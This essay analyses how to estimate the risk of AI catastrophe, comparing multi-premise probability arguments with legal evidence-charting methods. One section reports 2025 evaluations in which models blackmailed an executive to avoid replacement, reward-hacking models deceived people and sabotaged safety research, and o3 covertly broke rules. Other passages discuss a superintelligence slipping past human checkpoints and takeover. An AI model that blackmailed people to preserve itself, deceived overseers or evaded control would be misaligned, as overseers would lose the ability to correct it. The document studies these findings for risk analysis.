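Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too much, including people misusing safe systems and futures that are merely mediocre. Lifland agreed to leave out unrelated risks, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe. That question is worth asking alongside the six premises. Lifland also used those premises, with credences of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Lifland's credences match Carlsmith's exactly on premises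 1 and 6, and differ most on premises 3 to 5, which cover whether dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, cause serious harm and escape correction. The number of developers also matters most for these three premises.

### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

A more recent exchange began with a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog lists five ways to avoid this outcome and estimates the probability of each, assuming the others fail.

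| Way out | Chance that it works, if the others fail | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly current training methods make them safe. | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that make them safe. | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down. | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to kill or disempower everyone. | 20% | 2.6% |

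Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because he had conditioned on the earlier ways out having failed and thought each later one remained plausible even then. In Silver's case, by contrast, a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest. Bentham's Bulldog added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply all the probabilities an argument needs.

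Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that saying "I am conditioning" does not guarantee doing it well, and accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three faults. The most convincing charge concerns the two stages about safety. The third stage assumes that current methods have already failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog again includes directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning among his reasons for optimism there. Harms suggests merging the two stages, which gives a 91% chance that some method works. Merging them does not change the product, but it makes the claim easier to judge, and a person might accept 70% for each stage and still hesitate at 91%. If the third stage added nothing new, the final estimate would be 8.6%.

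Part of the disagreement was over what Bentham's Bulldog meant by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the term used to describe the second stage. The technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Harms criticized that technique, but a commenter argued that the blogger meant current safety methods in general. Harms conceded that much of the criticism might not apply in that case. Another commenter thought the blogger had used the term inconsistently. The broader reading makes the 70% figure for the second stage easier to defend, but it also leaves fewer methods for the third stage, which strengthens the charge of double counting.

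Harms also objects to the 60% chance given to shutting the systems down. That would require an AI to do something frightening, and people to notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, answered that if catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, survival needs only one of them to go right. That is true of the five stages as a whole, but each way of avoiding catastrophe can itself have several requirements. Harms's calculation has a weakness too, because an AI that frightened people badly would make them more likely both to notice it and to unite against it. So one in three is no better supported than 60%. Using it would raise the overall risk from 2.6% to 4.4%, or to about 15% if the third stage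 also gave no extra chance of survival.

The objection that the argument leaves out some routes to catastrophe is weaker. Harms mentions people misusing AI, but Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate estimate of about 8% for other ways AI could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment and a single hostile system among many safe ones are better examples of missing routes, although Harms doesn't give a probability for either.

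Bentham's Bulldog comes closest to the fallacy when he defends his result. He imagines someone who finds the details too hard to judge, gives each of the five steps 50%, and ends up at about 3%. With 50% for every step, the answer depends only on the number of steps. Harms prefers two stages, one for whether anyone builds superintelligence and one for whether things go well if they do, and the same rule would then give 25%. Harms also shows how such a rule can exaggerate the risk, since a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

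### The same objection to a pessimistic argument

Pessimists can commit the fallacy too. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist argues that an AI system that behaves well while people can still correct it may behave differently once it is too powerful to correct. The pessimist supposes that two dozen things change between those two periods, and argues that developers will not anticipate all of them and that some of their solutions will fail on the first try.

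An optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, and the pessimist calls the question stupid without answering it. If each of the 24 changes has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all do is only 29%. To reach 90% overall, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But the changes may not be independent. Training on many pictures taught image generators a great deal about hands, birds, composition and colour together, though someone could once have argued that a generator would have to master each separately and would surely fail at one.

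Readers of the dialogue pointed out a gap in the analogy. Developers improved image generators over many attempts, and a bad picture harms nobody, while the pessimist describes a first attempt that has to succeed. One reader suggested looking at how developers deal with smaller problems. If a team keeps fixing problems only after they appear, it is less likely to prevent the next one, and it deserves less trust with a large problem than a team that has prevented every small one. Such a record would be better evidence of whether safety carries over than a count of the things that might change.

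### When an estimate counts as an instance

The host of the show *Doom Debates*, who had debated Bentham's Bulldog, warned him that the fallacy was a trap. But in the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the host admitted being unable to identify what was wrong with the stages Bentham's Bulldog used. Without a specific error, the warning is no reason to change any particular number.

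A critic who thinks someone has updated too little should name a fact that the earlier premises would make likely and explain why it should raise a later credence. For Carlsmith, the best candidate is the link between a trillion dollars of damage and complete disempowerment, which he took seriously himself. For Bentham's Bulldog, it is that the failure of current methods would suggest the safety problem is unusually hard, which should lower his hopes for better methods.

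Reluctance to use extreme probabilities needs a different test, in which the critic merges some of the stages and asks the same person to estimate the combined claim directly. For example, Bentham's Bulldog's stages imply a 91% chance that some safety method will work. If he gave that claim 80% when asked directly, he would have to revise at least one of his estimates. The test would not show which answer was wrong, since people can also misjudge a claim when they estimate it as a whole.

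To show that a stage is optional, the critic has to describe a route that avoids it and say roughly how likely that route is. Soares and Harms describe several such routes but give no probabilities.

On this evidence, Carlsmith's 5% is not a clear case of multiplying premises understating the risk. His shorter version gave the same result, and he had considered other routes to catastrophe and thought them minor. When he estimated each premise, he may still have updated too little on the earlier ones being true, which could make 5% too low. But correcting that would not raise his estimate to 77% unless he also adopted Soares's views on how hard it is to make AI systems safe and how badly institutions would respond.

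## The case for charting the argument without numbers

Carlsmith assigns a probability of 40% to the premise that safe AI systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy, while Soares assigns it 90%. These numbers show where the two disagree but not why. To judge whose estimate is better, a reader needs to know what evidence each relies on, what general beliefs connect that evidence to the premise, and how the other would reply. Legal scholars in one tradition hold that people should write all this down before assigning any numbers, and that numbers may add little after that.

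### Wigmore's chart

John Henry Wigmore published his chart method in 1913. He thought lawyers had studied which evidence a court may hear but neglected how that evidence proves a claim. In *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a guide for British courts, Roberts and Aitken say he aimed to state why a mass of evidence persuades people, and why they would have concluded something else if part of it had been different. Nobody can keep hundreds of facts in mind at once, so Wigmore put them in a diagram.

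The analyst starts at the top of the chart with the ultimate fact to be proved, such as "A murdered V". This differs from "the evidence proves beyond reasonable doubt that A murdered V", which can be false even if A is guilty. The analyst then divides the ultimate fact into the intermediate facts it requires. For murder, V must be dead, and A must have caused the death, intended it, and had no lawful justification or excuse.

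Next, the analyst makes a numbered list of every proposition in the case and draws a symbol for each. Arrows run upward from the evidence, through any intermediate steps, to the facts it supports. Suppose a neighbour testifies that A ran from V's house on the night of the killing. One arrow leads from the testimony to the proposition that A did run from the house, and another leads from that proposition to the proposition that A caused V's death.

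Each arrow rests on a *generalisation*, a belief about how the world usually works, which also goes on the chart. The first arrow assumes that neighbours can usually recognise each other at night, and the second assumes that people who run from the scene of a killing usually had a part in it. Roberts and Aitken observe that such beliefs often look less convincing once somebody spells them out.

The analyst also adds *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a proposition or the step from one proposition to the next. The defence might accept that A ran but say that A was fetching help. It might deny that the neighbour saw A, or offer new facts that support a rival account, such as that a business partner had threatened V.

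A finished chart makes unsupported propositions easy to see, because every line of argument has to end in evidence before the court, common knowledge, a generalisation or an openly stated assumption. It also shows how much of the argument an objection undermines. For example, an alibi that places A a hundred miles away refutes the claim that A was in the room, but A might still have killed V from a distance, perhaps with poison.

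### How later scholars revised the method

Wigmore's own charts were hard to use. He had 22 symbols just for recording how strong he found the evidence, and most lawyers ignored the method. Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, found no sign that judges had ever relied on it, although Wigmore designed it partly for them.

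Terry Anderson, David Schum and William Twining simplified Wigmore's charting method in their textbook *Analysis of Evidence*. The analyst first settles who is asking and for what purpose, because a detective looking for suspects needs a different chart from a judge reviewing a conviction. The analyst then states the ultimate fact to be proved, divides it into intermediate facts, and writes down the main theories of the case. Finally, the analyst records the evidence, draws the chart and its accompanying list, and checks the result.

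A *theory of the case* is a short statement of what happened, such as that A deliberately stabbed V with a breadknife at home. Analysts use it to decide which evidence matters. Without one, the number of possible inferences quickly becomes unmanageable. Anderson and colleagues advise starting with the strongest theory available to each side, and they expect analysts to revise their theories as the chart grows. Roberts and Aitken think 20 or 30 propositions can be enough for useful progress, but that a fairly complete analysis of a decided case may need 250 to 300.

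Roberts and Aitken also advise leaving out Wigmore's symbols for the strength of evidence. The symbols recorded his own impressions on no common scale, and an impression drawn on a chart can look like a settled fact. Without the symbols, a chart shows how an argument fits together but not how strong it is. For example, a proposition with five lines of evidence leading to it may still be poorly supported.

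Leaving out numbers also avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, since splitting a premise into ten propositions on a chart does not lower anyone's estimate. Tillers (2010) similarly warns in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"* that because people cannot state all the grounds for their inferences, they may discount a conclusion too heavily if they consider only their doubts about the grounds they wrote down.

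### Links in a chain and strands in a cable

A chart can also show whether an argument still holds if one of its parts fails. In *Regina v Exall And Others*, an English case from 1866, Chief Baron Pollock told the jury that circumstantial evidence is like a rope, in which several cords together can hold a weight that one could not. He told them not to think of it as a chain, which fails if any link breaks.

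The High Court of Australia used a similar distinction in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990), an appeal against a conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Two undercover police officers said they had heard Shepherd taking instructions about the operation. Accomplices also implicated him, and the prosecution pointed to transactions that it said involved the proceeds. Shepherd argued that the jury had to find each underlying fact proved beyond reasonable doubt before inferring guilt from it.

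Justice Dawson replied that this standard applies to an intermediate fact only if it is an indispensable link in the reasoning. The evidence against Shepherd formed strands in a cable, so the jury could weigh it all together. Queensland Courts' guide for judges, *Circumstantial evidence*, uses the same distinction to explain when a judge should warn a jury that it must be sure of a particular fact.

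The structure can change the result a great deal. Hamer, in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction*, quotes an example from a judge in an earlier round of Shepherd's case. Suppose there are three independent facts, each 90% likely to be true. If any one of them would prove guilt, the chance that at least one is true is 99.9%. If guilt requires all three, the chance falls below 73%, and adding a fourth such fact brings it below 66%.

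Many cases combine the chain and the cable. In the murder case *R v Van Beelen*, the prosecution needed to show that the accused had been in contact with the victim, so contact was a link in the chain. Several pairs of matching trace materials supported that link, and together they formed a cable. Hamer concludes that a step does not have to meet the criminal standard alone if independent evidence supports the same conclusion.

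Separate lines of evidence can't always be combined, however. Tillers imagines two about an accident, one relevant only if the accident happened at a certain time and the other only if it happened at a different time. A jury can't add their weight together, because the accident can't have happened at both times.

AI risk arguments can be divided the same way, into *conjunctive* ones, which need all their premises to be true, and *disjunctive* ones, which need only one of several routes to work. Carlsmith's six premises are links in a chain, since his route to catastrophe fails if any of them is false. Soares's list of ways for humanity to fail works more like a cable, since he thinks any one of them could be enough. In both law and AI risk, the test is whether the conclusion could still hold if a given proposition were false.

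Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone, is one link in the argument, but it could come true through a sudden takeover or a slow accumulation of power. Evidence that AI systems could overwhelm people within days may have little bearing on the slow route, so the two routes belong on separate parts of the chart.

### The rule against piling inference on inference

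Some American courts distrusted long chains of inference so much that they barred juries from basing one inference on another. Their worry was reasonable. In *Cora Pub Inc v. Continental Casualty Co*, a dispute over whether an insurer could refuse a claim because of arson, a federal appeals court explained that unless the first inference is certain, doubt about it adds to the doubt about the second.

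Wigmore rejected the rule. "There is no such rule; nor can be," he wrote, in a passage that an Illinois court quoted in *Burns v. Prudential Insurance Co. of America* (1936). He thought it would make almost every trial impossible. For example, if police find that a murder defendant's gun has been fired, a jury might infer that the defendant fired it, and from that infer that the defendant's bullet killed the victim.

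The court in *Cora Pub* agreed that enforcing the rule consistently would make proof by circumstantial evidence virtually impossible, because people can divide most accepted inferences into smaller ones. Any rule that counts steps has this problem, because the number of inferences depends on how finely somebody describes the reasoning, just as the number of stages in a forecast depends on how the forecaster divides it.

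Some courts still follow the rule. Baruch, Fisher and Fisher report in *Knives Out* (2023) that the highest criminal court in Texas rejected it in 2007, but that some of the state's civil courts still reject a claim that depends on an inference drawn from another inference. Other courts have allowed a second inference only if the first is established as a fact or is the most reasonable one available. Wigmore praised an Arizona decision of this kind, but Tillers warns against taking the praise literally, because Wigmore based his charts on the assumption that individually weak inferences can be powerful together. On Tillers's reading, the test is whether all the evidence, for and against, proves the final fact to the required standard.

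A critic who dismisses the case for AI risk as speculation piled on speculation makes much the same complaint as these courts. The objection is useful only if the critic says which inference is weak and whether anything else supports the same conclusion.

### Comparing explanations

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo move further away from probabilities. In *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics* (2019), they argue that judges and juries decide cases by comparing explanations of the evidence. A good explanation accounts for more of the evidence, is consistent, and fits what people know about the world. In a civil case, the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution wins only if there is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that includes innocence.

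They argue that most evidence does not come with numbers and that jurors have no obvious way to supply them. They also point to a puzzle about claims with several parts. Suppose a claimant must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If the two are independent and each is 60% likely, each is more likely than not, but the probability of both is only 36%. It seems odd for the claimant to prove every part of the case and still lose. Comparing whole explanations avoids this problem.

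Edward Cheng, who favours a probabilistic account, had already offered another solution in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013). Cheng compares the probability of the claimant's story with that of each rival story. In this example, there is a 36% chance that both claims are true, 24% that only the first is, 24% that only the second is, and 16% that neither is. The claimant's story is more probable than each rival, so the claimant wins. The comparison that Allen and Pardo describe can therefore be made with probabilities.

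Yet the winning story is 64% likely to be false. A court may accept that because it has to decide for one side or the other, but a government has to decide how much to spend on precautions against an AI catastrophe, which requires at least a rough idea of the probability. Catastrophe could be less plausible than several other futures and still be likely enough to justify expensive precautions. Comparing explanations is more useful for narrower questions, such as why a model behaved badly in a test.

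### A chart of Carlsmith's third premise

Carlsmith and Soares differ widely on the premise about how hard *alignment* is, which means getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. Three sets of tests published in 2025 provide evidence about this premise.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models in simulated companies. In one test, a model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers tried to blackmail the executive, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

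Another Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It then began to deceive people and sabotage safety research in other tests. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks it carried out as an agent.

The third paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a training method intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. After training, the rate of such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also recognised more often that it was in a test.

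The table sets out one possible chart. Propositions 2, 3 and 4 divide the premise into parts, all of which it needs.

| No. | Proposition | Place in the chart | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power in unintended ways but look attractive to deploy. | Fact to be proved | Propositions 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Ordinary training often produces systems that would seek power in unintended ways. | Needed for 1 | Inference from 5 and 6 |
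| 3 | Preventing this takes much more effort than building a system that merely looks safe enough. | Needed for 1 | Inference from 6 and 7 |
| 4 | Systems with this flaw still look attractive to deploy. | Needed for 1 | Inference from 9 |
| 5 | Models from several developers resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. | Supports 2 | 2025 evaluation |
| 6 | A model that learned to cheat also became deceptive, and standard safety training only partly corrected it. | Supports 2 and 3 | 2025 evaluation |
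| 7 | Special training greatly reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them. | Bears on 3 in both directions | 2025 evaluation |
| 8 | Current models' behaviour in artificial tests indicates how APS systems will behave in real use. | Connects 5, 6 and 7 to 2 and 3 | Generalisation |
| 9 | Developers under competitive pressure will deploy useful systems despite signs of danger. | Supports 4 | Generalisation |
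| 10 | Models may act differently when they recognise a test, and some tests leave them few harmless options. | Defeater for 8 | 2025 evaluations |

Propositions 5 and 6 are strands, because either could give some support to proposition 2 without the other. But all the test results depend on proposition 8. If behaviour in artificial tests is weak evidence about future systems, all three results lose most of their force. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Evidence from real use, or from comparing successive generations of models, would help more.

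Proposition 10 could make the tests understate or overstate the problem. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, compared with about 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. That suggests tests may understate the problem. But the researchers deliberately limited the model's alternatives, which may have made blackmail more common than it would be in practice.

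Allen and Pardo's approach is useful here because it compares competing explanations. The model may tend to protect itself or its goals, or it may have been acting out the story it had been given. The higher rate when the model said the scenario was real fits the first explanation somewhat better, but it doesn't rule out the second, because the model could have said this as part of the story.

Proposition 3, which contains the claim about difficulty, has the weakest support. None of the evaluations compared the effort needed to build safe and unsafe systems. The large fall in covert actions suggests that training can work, unless the model mainly learned to behave well in tests. Anthropic's study of cheating also found a fairly simple remedy. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped it from developing the other bad behaviour.

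The support for proposition 4 is also incomplete. Companies had already released many of the models in the blackmail tests, but Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may have looked attractive to deploy because they rarely behaved badly outside tests, which would not show that developers will knowingly deploy dangerous ones.

Someone else could reasonably divide the premise differently or add other evidence. Carlsmith and Soares could accept this whole chart and still keep their estimates of 40% and 90%, but they would know that new evidence about propositions 3 and 8 would be especially useful to them.

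### Two reconstructions without numbers

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument more loosely, in three steps. First, any superhuman AI system that people build is likely to be "goal-directed". Second, if such systems exist, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Third, if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. In the third step, the systems could bring this about either by destroying humanity quickly or by gradually gaining control of its resources.

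Grace lists reasons for each step and then looks for gaps. One gap is that "goal-directed" means different things in the first two steps. Businesses have good reasons to want systems that can carry out a task without constant instructions, but the second step requires systems that pursue a goal so consistently that they try to control anything that could affect it. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, without ever looking for new ways to make it tidier. Someone could give the first two steps a probability of 90% each and multiply them without noticing the change in meaning.

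For each gap, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. If the problem with "goal-directed" is serious, for example, AI systems might plan how to make Walmart more profitable without trying to take over anything else. Readers can compare these descriptions with how AI develops. One describes a world where most demand is for systems that transform inputs in known ways without trying to bring about outcomes. That looks less likely now that companies compete to sell AI agents, though those agents might never pursue goals in the stronger sense.

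*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to set out three of the opposing arguments found in the media as numbered premises and conclusions. It does not attribute the complete arguments to particular critics, some of whom might object to how it fills in the missing steps.

The "distraction argument" holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. It concludes that such talk distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. They find little evidence for the argument as a whole. Writing out the conclusion also shows that the argument is about priorities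 in public debate, so even if it were sound, it would not show that catastrophe is unlikely.

According to the "argument from human frailty", AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so if people reduce those failings, they largely don't need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that some dangers might arise from many people's individually reasonable actions. A defender could call every such case a human failing, but then the premise would have almost no content. People might also need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most.

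In the "checkpoints" argument, humanity has several chances to survive, and one success might be enough. People could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, deny it access to dangerous weapons, or shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could use the same skills in planning, persuasion and hacking to get around every checkpoint after the first. They have more hope that people will decide not to build one, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate to prevent it.

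Numbered premises make it easier to see whether a conclusion follows, but they can leave out the generalisations that Wigmore's method requires. The reply about the later checkpoints assumes that much greater intelligence would let a system overcome human control. Grace questions this because much of human power comes from shared knowledge, cooperation and a place in society. Swoboda and colleagues could answer that a superintelligence would also be better at gaining knowledge and allies. A Wigmore chart would show both Grace's objection and that answer beside the inference from intelligence to control.

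## The case that neither charts nor numbers can carry the weight

A chart can put an objection beside the inference it attacks, but it cannot supply missing evidence. Some sceptics think the evidence about AI catastrophe is too thin to give a reliable answer, however it is arranged. Some of their objections apply only to probabilities, while others also apply to charts without numbers.

### No reference class, no theory and no track record

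In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster cannot persuade a sceptic to accept a probability of human extinction from AI by pointing to past cases, to a theory, or to a good record of earlier forecasts.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a *reference class*, a set of earlier cases that resemble the new one. It matters little if another reasonable choice of class would change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by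 AI would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only today's technology.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to ruin global agriculture, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also calculate roughly how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

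That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine forecaster F, who knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G, who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

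The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every true probability were below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. But skill at predicting events such as dam failures might not carry over to questions about superintelligence.

Splitting the conclusion into premises does not supply the missing evidence. Carlsmith's last four premises have no good reference class either, so their probabilities are guesses, and so is the product. Splitting does help with checking forecasters, because his credences lie between 40% and 95%, and a track record separates good forecasters from bad ones much faster in that range than it does for tiny risks. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, and the last two premises would come true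 too late for the score to be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at numbers used in public policy. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights. A chart could record those insights, but it would have the same gaps in evidence as the numbers. Even without a number attached, no track record supports the generalisation that today's tests indicate how future systems will behave.

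### Deciding without a probability

The political argument is that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If a 10% risk of extinction is a guess, a government that restricts AI because of it cannot justify the restriction to people who guess differently, even though a 10% risk sounds like a strong reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the risk of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. But the number was still useful, because nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that she was an optimist.

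Hickman (2024) replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, though not officially for her employer, the forecasting platform Metaculus. She argues that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and complement tools such as scenario planning. Accountability works better for forecasts of AI progress than for forecasts of extinction, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

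Refusing to give a probability does not avoid the need to weigh the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that a government values at a loss of $100 trillion. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above

10 billion / (0.5 × 100 trillion) = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

A government that accepts these figures but rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%.

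Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the inputs to the calculation above. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If a precaution might increase the risk, the calculation no longer gives a threshold. They therefore prefer policies, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, that help or at least do no harm even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

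This is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle every case. Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend measures such as promoting open model releases, which they concede might make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if they consider this danger less pressing than the dangers of concentrating AI in a few hands. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that they label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. Giving a risk low priority requires judging its weight, even without assigning it a number.

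In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking for more than one number. Lohn imagines a person who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side certainly has a star, so the person's *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Four sides might have one, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone how much of the die is still unknown.

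The same problem can arise when an expert gives a 25% probability of AI catastrophe. The expert might have strong evidence both ways, with a belief of 25% in catastrophe and 75% in its absence. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% in catastrophe and 0.3% in its absence, which makes the plausibility of catastrophe 99.7%. Policymakers would want to know which the expert meant, and Lohn recommends asking separately about the evidence for and against.

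These numbers are still guesses, as Lohn admits, and combining them requires further choices. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and each assigns the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of about 4%. Another gives 32%, because it treats their disagreement as ignorance. Lohn's two questions are probably more useful than the formulas for combining the answers.

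### The charge that no observation could count against the argument

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and an analogy with evolution. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the debate, but their objection still deserves an answer.

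The book's online supplement lists misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that training produces "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so these cases fit human-like drives better. Their reply weakens the claim that the drives are alien, but it isn't very reassuring because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also be disastrous.

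Barnett and colleagues object more strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because developers trained it to act that way. They compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, they argue, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

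The comparison relies on what people already know about coworkers, hardly any of whom are poisoners. Nobody has a similar record of the motives of very capable AI systems. But if bad behaviour supports a theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least slightly. Suppose a person has a credence of 50% in the theory of dangerous drives, expects a 20% chance of seeing blackmail in a certain test, and would move to 60% on seeing it. If the test finds no blackmail, the person's credence should fall to 47.5%, so that the two possible results average 50%:

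0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.50.

So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat friendliness as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely. Their case would be more convincing if they had said beforehand how much several years of friendliness should lower their confidence.

This objection also applies to charts. The chart of Carlsmith's third premise includes the defeater that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Someone could use that defeater to dismiss every good result while accepting every bad one. To prevent this, whoever draws the chart would have to say which results would weaken the premise, and apply the same doubts to good and bad results.

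The charge is less damaging to an explicit chain than to the book. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares do not lay out their premises clearly, which makes the book hard to answer. Carlsmith's fourth premise, by contrast, requires power-seeking systems to do more than $1 trillion of damage. If companies used APS systems widely for decades without damage on that scale, the premise would be false.

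Sceptics can use a chain without accepting any probabilities. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checks each link in the classic sequence of intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment against evidence from 2023 to 2025. That evidence is now somewhat old, but readers can repeat the exercise with newer results.

The pessimists' claim that safety has to work on the first attempt is still hard to test in advance. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist some attempts at control but not all. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They also note that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. But the dispute is about failures that would not be survivable, unlike those OpenAI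 fixed or those of image generators.

Observations over the next few years may not help decide between the two sides. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, found that people with very different long-term views expect much the same things in the near term. If an observation is equally likely under both views, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it supports neither. Forecasters have tried to find exceptions by writing questions that resolve by 2030. The sceptics have also made some testable predictions. *AI is not normal technology* argues that their predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

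### Models that leave out the danger

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model must contain before it can test an argument for extinction risk. They begin with an example in which Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob objects that it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and that the Moon will move before the rocket can get there.

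An accurate prediction might need mathematics that Alice and Bob don't know. A rough model could still test Bob's argument, but it would have to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the length of the flight. A model with a stationary Moon would be useless, however precise otherwise, because it would leave out the problem that worries Bob. Even a model with all three features might fail, for example because it omits the Moon's diameter.

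Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They name this claim after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument they examine has four steps. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly. Second, a system with a flawed goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources. Third, humans need those surroundings to survive. Fourth, a powerful enough system will get around any restriction. For example, a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade someone to help it, copy itself to another computer or rub out the chalk.

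A model that tests this argument has to represent each step. It cannot give the AI two actions labelled "help" and "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the argument. Almost everything in the modelled world must be open to change, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The AI also needs a way around its restrictions, such as other agents that respond to it. Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse. For a rigorous result, experts would also have to find a strategy for each of the AI's possible goals and prove that it is near-optimal. They can do that for some toy problems and some variants of poker, but not for the real world.

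Experiments might avoid this difficulty, but they could require building the systems that people fear. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real. They do not conclude that the risk is low. A model that cannot represent a danger would show none whether or not it existed, so its result is no evidence of safety.

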